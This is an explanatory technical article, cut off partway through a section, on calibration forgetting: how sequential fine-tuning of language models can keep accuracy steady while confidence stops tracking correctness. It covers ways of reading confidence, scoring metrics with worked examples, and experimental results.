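# Calibration forgetting in sequential fine-tuning of language models

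## What is calibration forgetting?

Calibration forgetting is a side effect of further training in which a language model stays about as accurate as before, but its confidence becomes a worse guide to whether its answers are right. Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 that serves as the model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The effect matters most for models that go through several rounds of specialised training, because developers usually check that accuracy has held up after each round and often check nothing else.

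Suppose a firm trains a general-purpose model on medical questions, then legal ones, then financial ones, and gives it the same 1,000-question reasoning test before and after. The model gets 800 questions right both times. Before the training, it gives about 93% confidence to 700 of its answers, of which 650 are right, and 50% confidence to the other 300, of which 150 are right. Afterward, it gives about 95% confidence to all 1,000 answers, although only 800 are right.

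Users are still considerably worse off with the retrained model. Under a rule that sends every answer below 70% confidence to a human reviewer, the original model sent 300 answers for review, including 150 of its 200 mistakes. The retrained model sends none, so all 200 of its mistakes go out unreviewed. A reviewer with time to check 300 of its answers might as well pick them at random, and would expect to find 60 mistakes.

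*Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), the study closest to this subject, lists the decisions that depend on confidence: abstention (the system declines to answer), routing (it hands the question to another model or tool) and escalation (it hands the question to a person). For example, a clinical system may need to answer "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing, so that a clinician takes the case (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026, *Metacognition in LLMs*). Ordinary users also rely on confidence, though informally. They tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds sure and double-check a right one that sounds hesitant, according to research cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026). That paper also found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model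 families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who fine-tunes one of these models and wants a baseline therefore has to measure calibration themselves or look for independent tests.

### Training in stages

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on a smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. Both stages minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026). Chat assistants usually go through a further stage with a different objective, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer.

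Sequential fine-tuning means training a model on several tasks or domains in turn, with each step starting from the weights left by the previous one. Shihab and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights fixed and training small added matrices. They used a rank of 16. At that rank, for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix with nearly 17 million numbers, LoRA trains two thin matrices with about 131,000 numbers in total. The model adds their product to the original matrix, so its outputs can change even though the original weights stay fixed.

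Researchers have long known that later training can sharply reduce a model's performance on earlier tasks, which they call catastrophic forgetting. Accuracy tests can reveal this decline, but not calibration forgetting, which is the loss of calibration through later training. Work linking the two goes back at least to *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), which found that models pretrained to fill in hidden words were well calibrated at that task, and argued that full fine-tuning makes them less likely to stay well calibrated.

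### Where the number comes from

Researchers use four common methods to derive a confidence score from a language model's outputs, because the model has no built-in measure of confidence in its answers.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to read the probability it gives the answer's tokens. If the model puts 0.82 on the letter B in a multiple-choice question, its confidence in B is 0.82. This works less well for longer answers, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the sentence grows. The same answer can also be worded in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the answer's probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

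Measuring agreement across samples avoids this problem. The researcher asks the model the same question many times with some randomness, groups the replies by meaning, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven out of ten replies match, the confidence is 0.7, but getting that number requires running the model ten times.

Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read off the probability the model assigned to "True", which they call P(True). Finally, one can ask the model for a number ("How likely is it that your answer is correct, from 0 to 100%?"), which works with any chat model. Stated numbers are coarse, though. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which more than 75% of the confidences that leading models stated on a 0–100 scale fell on three values.

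These readings can differ in calibration for the same model. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on trivia questions and found a calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.068 for the stated number and 0.164 for the true/false judgement. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) works with four small models for which the true/false judgement is the better calibrated of the two. So fine-tuning may damage the calibration of one reading but not another. A before-and-after comparison means little unless it uses the same reading both times, preferably in the same prompt format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier work had tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, which leaves open how much of their miscalibration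 comes from the format.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so it also matters when they state their confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that confidence before the reasoning and confidence after it estimate different things. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so its confidence should match the share of attempts at that question that succeed. Afterwards, it has a particular answer to judge. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, its confidence beforehand should be 50% every time, while its confidence afterwards should ideally be high for the attempts that worked and low for the ones that failed.

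Measuring a model's confidence after it solves a problem, rather than before, usually helps, but not always. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence as a number both before and after solving each problem. On mathematics, Sonnet's confidence beforehand separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, while its confidence afterwards ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 79% of the time. On logic puzzles, Sonnet's confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 77% of the time beforehand but only 70% afterwards, and its calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47.

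### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is distinct from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of the overall confidence level.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Because its confidence never varies, a user can't use it to decide which answers to check. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, the 95% is far too high, but a user who noticed the pattern could identify every mistake.

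This distinction determines which repairs can work. If a model's confidence is too high but still higher for answers that are more likely to be right, a formula that maps the old numbers to lower ones can fix it. Kadavath and colleagues saw something like this in models trained with human feedback. The models looked miscalibrated, but a single adjustment to the temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens all the output probabilities together) brought them fairly close to calibrated on several tests. If every answer carries 95%, no such formula can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, because it must turn equal inputs into equal outputs. The firm in the opening example could get a calibrated model by relabeling every 95% as 80%, but its reviewer would still be picking at random.

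That example combines both failures, but the direct evidence for them is uneven. Shihab and colleagues tracked calibration error and conformal coverage through sequential fine-tuning. Conformal coverage is how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one, when the set is built to do so at a chosen rate. Neither measure isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the loss of discrimination during sequential fine-tuning is less well documented than the drift of confidence away from accuracy. Fine-tuning can also help. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence generally improved both calibration and discrimination.

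### Why there is something to forget

Base models are often well calibrated, although nobody trains them to be. Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions and found that the largest gave well-calibrated probabilities, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's chart for GPT-4, which shows that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

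*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation. It starts from how much a model's sampled answers agree. For any question, a model assigns some probability to every possible reply. The paper groups replies with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and adds up the probability in each group. The group with the highest total is the model's prediction, and that total is the model's confidence.

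Suppose the model is miscalibrated, so that on questions where its confidence is 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. A simple adjustment would lower its cross-entropy loss. Whenever its confidence is 70%, the probabilities of the replies in the top group could be scaled down to total 60%, and the rest scaled up to total 40%. The average loss on those questions would fall by 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023. Pretraining reduces exactly this loss over a very large number of steps, so it should already have made an adjustment this simple. If no such adjustment is left, the model is calibrated.

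Nakkiran and colleagues split the argument into three steps, and the steps are not equally secure.

- They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of its confidence levels can lower its loss.
- They assume that pretraining leaves no easily learnable improvement unused. Earlier theoretical work proves a weaker version of this.
- They conjecture that the adjustment is easy to learn when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall, it must start shifting probabilities at the first token. What they prove is that a small circuit could represent the adjustment if it had access to the model's confidence at each point in the reply. That is not yet a proof that training would find it.

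The theory therefore applies only when the training uses cross-entropy or a similar loss, the questions resemble the training data, and the model can predict its answer before it starts responding. The last condition often fails when the model reasons at length first, because the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet done.

More than 650 evaluations fit this pattern well. They cover models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On mathematics, the same models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. Their most common answer was almost always right but had only a thin plurality. Many models given further training were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with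 only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

Kalai and colleagues gave a shorter argument of the same kind two months earlier. They rescale the probability of every text whose probability is above a single threshold, and show that miscalibration at that threshold equals the slope of the loss, which is close to zero once training has settled. They note that this is a weaker property than low calibration error across all confidence levels.

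The theory has two limits that matter for forgetting. First, it concerns only calibration. A model that gave every answer 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem does not explain why base models have any discrimination to lose. Second, it covers only the kind of data the model trains on. Supervised fine-tuning on financial documents uses the right loss and may well produce good calibration on financial questions, but that loss does not penalise miscalibration on a reasoning test or on the medical questions from two rounds earlier.

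### An unsettled name

No paper appears to use the phrase "calibration forgetting", and there is no agreed alternative. Oh and Hwang (2024) use "calibration degradation" in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, and *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) uses "poor calibration". *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) uses "calibration preservation" for the opposite outcome. Shihab and colleagues use "coverage collapse" and "calibration-accuracy dissociation", and trace the dissociation to older work on models whose test data differed from their training data.

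The names are also associated with different measurements. Coverage collapse concerns sets of candidate answers and the threshold for including an answer in a set. The work on calibration preservation scores a single stated confidence value with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. A model could do badly on one of these measurements and tolerably on the other, so applying a finding under one name to the others requires checking what the researchers measured.

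## How is the loss measured?

Researchers measure calibration forgetting by giving a model the same questions before and after further training. For each answer, they record the model's confidence and whether the answer is right (1) or wrong (0). The standard scores summarise these numbers in different ways, and one score can show a loss of calibration where another shows none.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.3, and 15 of those are right. At both levels its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated on this test.

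### Three common scores

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, in 1950 for weather forecasts. With N answers, confidence p and mark y, the formula is:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, a right answer at 0.9 confidence has a squared error of 0.01 and a wrong one has 0.81, so the errors for the 50 answers at 0.9 add up to 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.5. The errors for the 50 answers at 0.3 add up to 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09 = 10.5. The total is 15, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.15.

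To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and compare the two averages in each bin:

ECE = Σ wₖ × |aₖ − pₖ|

Here wₖ is the share of all answers in bin k, aₖ is their accuracy and pₖ is their mean confidence. Both gaps are zero in the example, so the ECE is 0.

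AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

AUROC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (number right × number wrong)

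The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and the two tie in 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750. Each tie counts as half, so the score is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

### What the Brier score is made of

The Brier score is the sum of three terms: one for calibration, one for discrimination and one that depends only on accuracy. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). If a is the overall accuracy and each group k contains answers with the same confidence, then:

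Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. Despite its name, reliability is a penalty, so a higher value is worse. Uncertainty measures the variance of the right and wrong marks rather than the model's confidence, so it is the same for any two models with the same accuracy.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the full derivation. Within one group, a share aₖ of the answers are right and each have a loss of (1 − pₖ)², and the rest each have a loss of pₖ². The average loss simplifies to (pₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). The first term is zero when the confidence equals the group's accuracy. The second term remains whatever the confidence, because right and wrong answers in the group have the same confidence. Its average over all groups equals the uncertainty minus the resolution. In the example,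 reliability is 0, resolution is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.09 and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the loss is again 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers a more intuitive reading of reliability and resolution. It scores the same answers with three sets of confidence values: the model's own, a recalibrated set that replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level, and a constant set that assigns the overall accuracy to every answer. Reliability is how much the Brier score falls when the recalibrated values replace the model's own. Resolution is how much lower the Brier score is with the recalibrated values than with the constant set.

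Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, and equals it only when every group is entirely right or entirely wrong. Uncertainty is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time but only 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time, so a resolution of 0.04 is poor for the first model and close to perfect for the second. Dividing resolution by uncertainty corrects for this difference and gives an index from 0 to 1. Both terms are variances, as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) shows explicitly, so the index is the share of the variance in correctness that confidence accounts for. In the example it is 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375. Psychologists have long used this kind of index on people. In *Measures of discrimination skill in probabilistic judgment*, Yaniv, Yates and Smith (1991) built one from Murphy's earlier work and corrected it for bias.

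### Three ways to get worse

Now suppose further training changes the model's confidence but none of its answers, so the same 60 are still right. In case A, the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. In case B, it gives every answer 0.6. In case C, the answers that had 0.9 now have 0.99, and those that had 0.3 now have 0.8.

| | Confidence | Brier | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Resolution / uncertainty | AUROC |
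|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.375 | 0.81 |
| Case A | 0.95 for all | 0.3625 | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Case B | 0.6 for all | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Case C | 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.279 | 0.295 | 0.129 | 0.09 | 0.375 | 0.81 |

ECE does not detect the loss in case B. It is 0 before and after, although the model's confidence no longer carries any information about which answers are right. Milder versions occur in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated by models, measured from agreement across samples, and derived from the models' internal activity. The three had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but agreement across samples had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The comparison is a little rough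 because the three figures come from different sets of questions.

AUROC does not detect case C because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. Rescaling those values leaves AUROC unchanged, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes. Real models can show the same pattern. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, by Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), Qwen3-14B correctly answered only 27% of factual questions about entities. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81, the same as in the example, and an ECE of 0.53.

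Case C still does harm. If a system sends every answer with confidence below 0.5 to a human reviewer, it sends 50 answers from the original model, 35 of them wrong, and none from the retrained one. Moving the cut-off to 0.9 sends the same 50 answers to the reviewer again, which no cut-off can do in case B.

The Brier score gets worse in all three cases, but it doesn't show why. Case C scores worse than case B (0.279 against 0.24), even though C is much easier to repair. Relabelling 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.8 as 0.3 brings case C back to 0.15, but no relabelling can improve case B.

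"Calibration forgetting" therefore refers to two different losses, a rise in reliability error (cases A and C) and a fall in resolution (cases A and B). A fine-tuning study that reports only ECE can't distinguish case A from case C or detect case B.

### Conformal coverage

The measures above use only the model's confidence in the answer it chose. Conformal coverage, the main measure in the work of Shihab and colleagues, uses the probabilities of all the options. These probabilities are used to build a set of candidate answers, and coverage is how often the set contains the right one.

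The developer first chooses a target, such as 90%. Each option gets a nonconformity score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that option, so unlikely options have high scores. To find the threshold, the developer takes held-out questions with known answers, computes the score of the right answer to each and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With 200 questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 181st score, because 201 × 0.9 is 180.9, which rounds up to 181. For a new question, the set contains every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

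Suppose the 181st score is 2.53, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. The set then contains every option with at least that probability. If the model gives four options probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first three.

The method guarantees the target if the new question comes from the same source as the 200 held-out ones and the same model scores them all, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 181 is at least 181/201, or just over 90%.

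Fine-tuning breaks the condition because it changes the model. Suppose the retrained model gives the same four options 93%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Its top answer hasn't changed, so its accuracy on this question is the same, but under the old 8% threshold the set now contains only that answer. If the second option is correct, the new set omits the correct answer, which the old set included. Coverage can therefore fall a lot while accuracy stays steady, as it did in the experiments by Shihab and colleagues.

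A drop in coverage under an old threshold shows that the scores have moved, but not that the model has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Refitting the threshold restores the target coverage for any model, even a useless one. For example, a model that gives 25% to each of four options meets a 90% coverage target by listing all four every time. A coverage figure therefore means little without the average set size. The coverage guarantee also needs a fixed list of options, so it applies directly to multiple-choice questions but not to free-form answers.

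### Bins and tied values

The choice of bins can hide miscalibration or make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to 50 answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.9 to another 50, of which 70% are right. With a separate bin for each confidence value, the ECE is 0.2. With one bin from 0.5 to 1, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.8, so the errors cancel and the ECE is 0.

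Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds few answers. If a model is right 70% of the time in the long run, its accuracy on ten answers will differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average, just by chance. ECE counts these gaps as miscalibration. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) warns that equal-width bins are biased when samples are small or confidence is concentrated, and fine-tuning can concentrate it. If most answers end up between 0.9 and 1, ten equal-width bins put nearly all of them together and treat 0.91 and 0.99 alike. Bins with equal numbers of answers partly avoid this problem.

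Small samples also inflate measured resolution. If a model assigns confidence at random to 100 answers in ten groups, the groups will still differ in accuracy by chance, and resolution divided by uncertainty will average about 0.09 instead of 0. With 1,000 answers, it will average about 0.009. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* similarly notes that a decomposition computed from a sample overstates how good the score could become after recalibration. It is safer to fit the recalibration on one set of questions and score it on another.

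Ties matter because stated confidence is coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight confidence values across the dataset, and more than half of its answers were stated at exactly 95%. A user who discarded the least confident 23.6% of answers would get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To get past 98%, the user would have to discard 39.7%, because the model stated no confidence value in between.

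The treatment of tied confidence values can change the result of a comparison. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways of reading confidence by plotting accuracy against the share of answers discarded and measuring the area under the curve. Some researchers join the points with straight lines, as if a user could stop halfway between two confidence values, while others use steps. Agreement across four samples ranked first of the five with straight lines (0.808) but last with the steps the paper recommends (0.683).

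AUROC can mislead in a similar way when confidences are tied. The formula printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only the pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher confidence than the wrong one. Under that rule, the original model in the worked example scores 0.66 instead of 0.81, and a model with constant confidence scores 0 instead of 0.5. If fine-tuning leaves a model with fewer distinct confidence values, giving ties no credit will exaggerate the loss of discrimination.

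Reading the probabilities the model assigns to the digits, not just the number it writes, breaks most ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues did this and got at least 630 distinct values on each of four datasets, up from at most 12. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the extra values gave users a finer choice of cut-offs but little new information about which answers were right.

### Few wrong answers and mixed questions

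AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its precision depends on the rarer of the two. A model that gets 95% of 1,000 questions right leaves 50 wrong answers. Each accounts for a fiftieth of the AUROC, so five of them can move it by as much as 0.1. The same happens when right answers are rare. Xi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions per benchmark. For the smaller of their two models, the margin of error on the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.015 on a trivia benchmark where it got 66% right, and 0.040 on a hard one where it got 6% right. Its AUROC on the hard benchmark was 0.531, which is within that margin of the 0.5 expected by chance.

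AUROC also depends on which questions a test mixes together. If the 50 answers at 0.9 in the worked example are all medical and the 50 at 0.3 are all legal, the overall AUROC is still 0.81. Within each subject, however, it is 0.5, because the model gives every answer in a subject the same confidence. The overall score reflects only the model's higher confidence in medicine, where it is more accurate. Tests of sequential fine-tuning often cover several domains, so a pooled AUROC can hold steady while discrimination within each domain disappears.

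Xi and colleagues found a gap of this kind between questions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right, but it mostly detected which questions the model could answer. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was about 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for the other model. These figures were 0.07 to 0.24 lower than its overall AUROC on every dataset.

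### Comparing models of different accuracy

ECE and the Brier score both change when accuracy changes, even if the model's confidence doesn't. If every answer has a confidence of q and the accuracy is a, the ECE is |a − q| and the Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). For example, if a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and its accuracy falls from 80% to 77% after fine-tuning, its ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.18 and its Brier score from 0.183 to 0.210, although its confidence hasn't changed. Calibration forgetting only requires accuracy to stay near its earlier level, so part of a small rise in ECE may come from a small drop in accuracy.

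In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared small models with large ones, and models that reason at length with the same models answering directly, on five benchmarks. The more accurate model in a pair tended to have the lower ECE, and larger differences in accuracy tended to come with larger differences in ECE (correlation −0.67).

They then proposed a framework called ACE (Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation), which compares two models in three ways:

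- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This left a median of 78% of the questions.
- Distribution alignment keeps every answer but reweights one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's. To bring a model from 80% down to 77%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.77/0.80 and each wrong one 0.23/0.20.
- Candidate alignment pools both models' answers and asks each model to judge all of them.

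The model with the better raw score often lost its lead, in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models and up to 65% of those between reasoning and direct answering, depending on the setting. The winner stayed the same under all three methods in only 28% of 120 comparisons by ECE. Yang and colleagues recommend distribution alignment as the default, with instance alignment as a check. In 79% of cases, the two methods agreed on whether the winner changed.

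These corrections introduce distortions of their own. Reweighting the perfectly calibrated model in the worked example from 60% accuracy to 50% raises its ECE from 0 to about 0.06, because the weights change the accuracy at each confidence level but not the confidence itself. So a reversal doesn't prove that the raw ranking was wrong. The distortion is smaller when the accuracy gap is smaller (about 0.02 when reweighting to 57%), so the method is better suited to comparing one model before and after fine-tuning than to comparing two very different models. Instance alignment is also easy to apply before and after fine-tuning, by keeping only the questions whose outcome didn't change. However, this drops the questions whose outcome changed, which may be the ones where confidence matters most.

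AUROC doesn't depend directly on the share of right answers, but it can still shift if the remaining mistakes are on easier or harder questions. To account for this, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, which compares English with African languages, grades each English question by how many of up to 5,226 other models got it wrong. It then computes AUROC within ten difficulty bands and averages the results.

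### What a before-and-after test should report

A sound test uses the same questions, the same prompt format and the same way of reading confidence at both points, with results for each domain as well as overall. It should report at least the following:

- Accuracy, the number of wrong answers and the number of distinct confidence values, before and after. Without these, readers can't judge how precise the other figures are.
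- The share of answers with a usable confidence value. Qwen3-14B stated one in only 72% of its attempts on one of the benchmarks used by Xi and colleagues. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores refusals and unreadable replies on its four-option questions as random guesses at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would flatter models that refuse the hardest questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) leaves them out, because any value filled in would bias the comparison. If many values are missing, it is best to show both results.
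- ECE, with the bins specified, and mean confidence minus accuracy. ECE is the same size whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, so *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) pairs it with a signed gap.
- AUROC, with ties counted as half, and resolution divided by uncertainty. These are the figures that would reveal a loss of discrimination.
- The Brier score with its three parts, and the change in it question by question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* takes the difference between two models' squared errors on each question, averages the differences, and repeats this on 10,000 random resamples of the questions to get a 95% interval. Pairing removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others.
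- If the system uses sets of candidates, coverage and average set size under both the old threshold and a refitted one.

If accuracy has changed by more than a point or two, the test should also repeat the ECE and Brier comparisons on only the questions the model got right both before and after fine-tuning, or wrong both times.

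## What happens to confidence over a sequence of fine-tuning steps?

Few experiments have followed a language model's confidence through more than one round of training. In most of them, confidence became a worse guide to the model's mistakes while accuracy held up or improved. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, come closest to testing both kinds of failure. They trained two models on two domains in sequence and reported accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and a measure of discrimination. They call the damage to confidence "calibration forgetting".

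### Two domains in turn

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on two domains, one after the other, in both orders. One domain was chemistry, with four-option questions. The other was tool use, where the model reads the documentation for a piece of software and has to call the right function with the right inputs. Training on the second domain started from the weights produced by the first and used the same settings, with no replay of earlier examples. After each answer, the model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

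They used self-distillation fine-tuning, a method designed to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question and writes a reply. The teacher's prompt also includes a correct example answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for each token in the reply, including the tokens that state the confidence.

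The discrimination measure is strict pairwise ranking (SPR), which is AUROC without the half credit for ties. A model whose stated confidence is always 1.0 therefore scores 0.

| Model and test | Training so far | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tool use | None | 64.7% | 0.971 | 0.324 | 0.328 | 0.396 |
| | Chemistry | 66.2% | 0.991 | 0.329 | 0.331 | 0.166 |
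| | Chemistry, then tool use | 64.7% | 0.999 | 0.352 | 0.353 | 0.000 |
| Olmo, tool use | None | 54.4% | 0.911 | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.351 |
| | Chemistry | 50.0% | 0.872 | 0.381 | 0.391 | 0.360 |
| | Chemistry, then tool use | 69.1% | 0.985 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.349 |
| Qwen, chemistry | None | 30.9% | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.559 | 0.307 |
| | Tool use | 36.7% | 0.961 | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.353 |
| | Tool use, then chemistry | 46.2% | 0.968 | 0.513 | 0.508 | 0.230 |
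| Olmo, chemistry | None | 33.8% | 0.831 | 0.492 | 0.462 | 0.488 |
| | Tool use | 32.9% | 0.903 | 0.574 | 0.558 | 0.287 |
| | Tool use, then chemistry | 42.9% | 0.926 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 0.262 |

Qwen's tool-use results are the clearest case. Its accuracy was the same before and after the two rounds, but its SPR fell from 0.396 to zero, and by the end it stated a confidence of almost exactly 1 for every answer. Its ECE rose by less than 0.03 because the model was already far too confident at the start, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and ECE would have seen little change.

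Results on the other three sequences are more mixed. On tool use, Olmo's ECE improved, mainly because its accuracy rose. Its SPR hardly changed. On chemistry, both models' accuracy rose by more than nine points, but their SPR fell.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models only on the test domain, and these can be compared with the two-round models to see what the earlier round added. In all four comparisons, the two-round model's SPR was lower by 0.085 to 0.157, while accuracy differed by less than three points. ECE was higher in three of the four. Training in one domain first therefore seems to have left the models worse at judging their answers in the next. But much of the damage occurred with only one round of training. Training on tool use alone lowered Qwen's SPR in that domain to 0.085.

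The tests behind these results were small. The tool-use accuracies are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests that there were only 68 questions, and the chemistry accuracies fit a test of 210 questions. Qwen would then have had 44 right answers and 24 wrong ones on tool use, both before and after training, so an AUROC of about 0.6 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.14. The published tables give no margins of error.

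SPR also makes the loss look larger than AUROC would. An SPR of 0.396 is compatible with any AUROC from 0.396 to 0.698, depending on how many of the remaining pairs are ties. A model that picked its confidence values at random from a small set could score 0.396 without having any discrimination to lose.

The Brier scores help to rule this out. If Qwen had given every tool-use answer its initial mean confidence of 0.971, its Brier score would have been 0.333. Its actual score was 0.328, and varying confidence can score better than its own mean only if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones overall. After the two rounds, its actual score was 0.353, no better than constant confidence would give. Qwen therefore did lose some information about which answers were right, though its AUROC was never above 0.70.

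The training method limits how far the result applies to ordinary fine-tuning. The example answers shown to the teacher typically ended with a confidence of 1.0, so the training taught the student to state near-certainty. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that number with the model's own success rate over several attempts, Qwen's SPR after the same sequence was 0.510. This suggests that the stated confidence in the training data caused the collapse, and that two rounds of training need not cause it.

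Zhang and colleagues tested each two-round model only on the domain it had learned last. They did not test whether a model trained on chemistry and then on tool use still assigned lower confidence to its wrong chemistry answers, which would be the most direct test of forgetting.

### Coverage across eight sequences

Shihab and colleagues tested many more sequences and did go back to earlier tasks, but measured conformal coverage instead of discrimination. They fine-tuned five models: Pythia 410M and 1.4B, Llama-3 1B and 8B, and Mistral 7B. Each model went through eight sequences, with three random seeds per sequence. They applied LoRA updates to the attention layers, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and three passes over each task's training data.

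After every task, the researchers measured accuracy, ECE, and coverage against a 90% target. The main coverage figures use a threshold fitted before the later training, so they show what happens when a developer updates the model without refitting the threshold.

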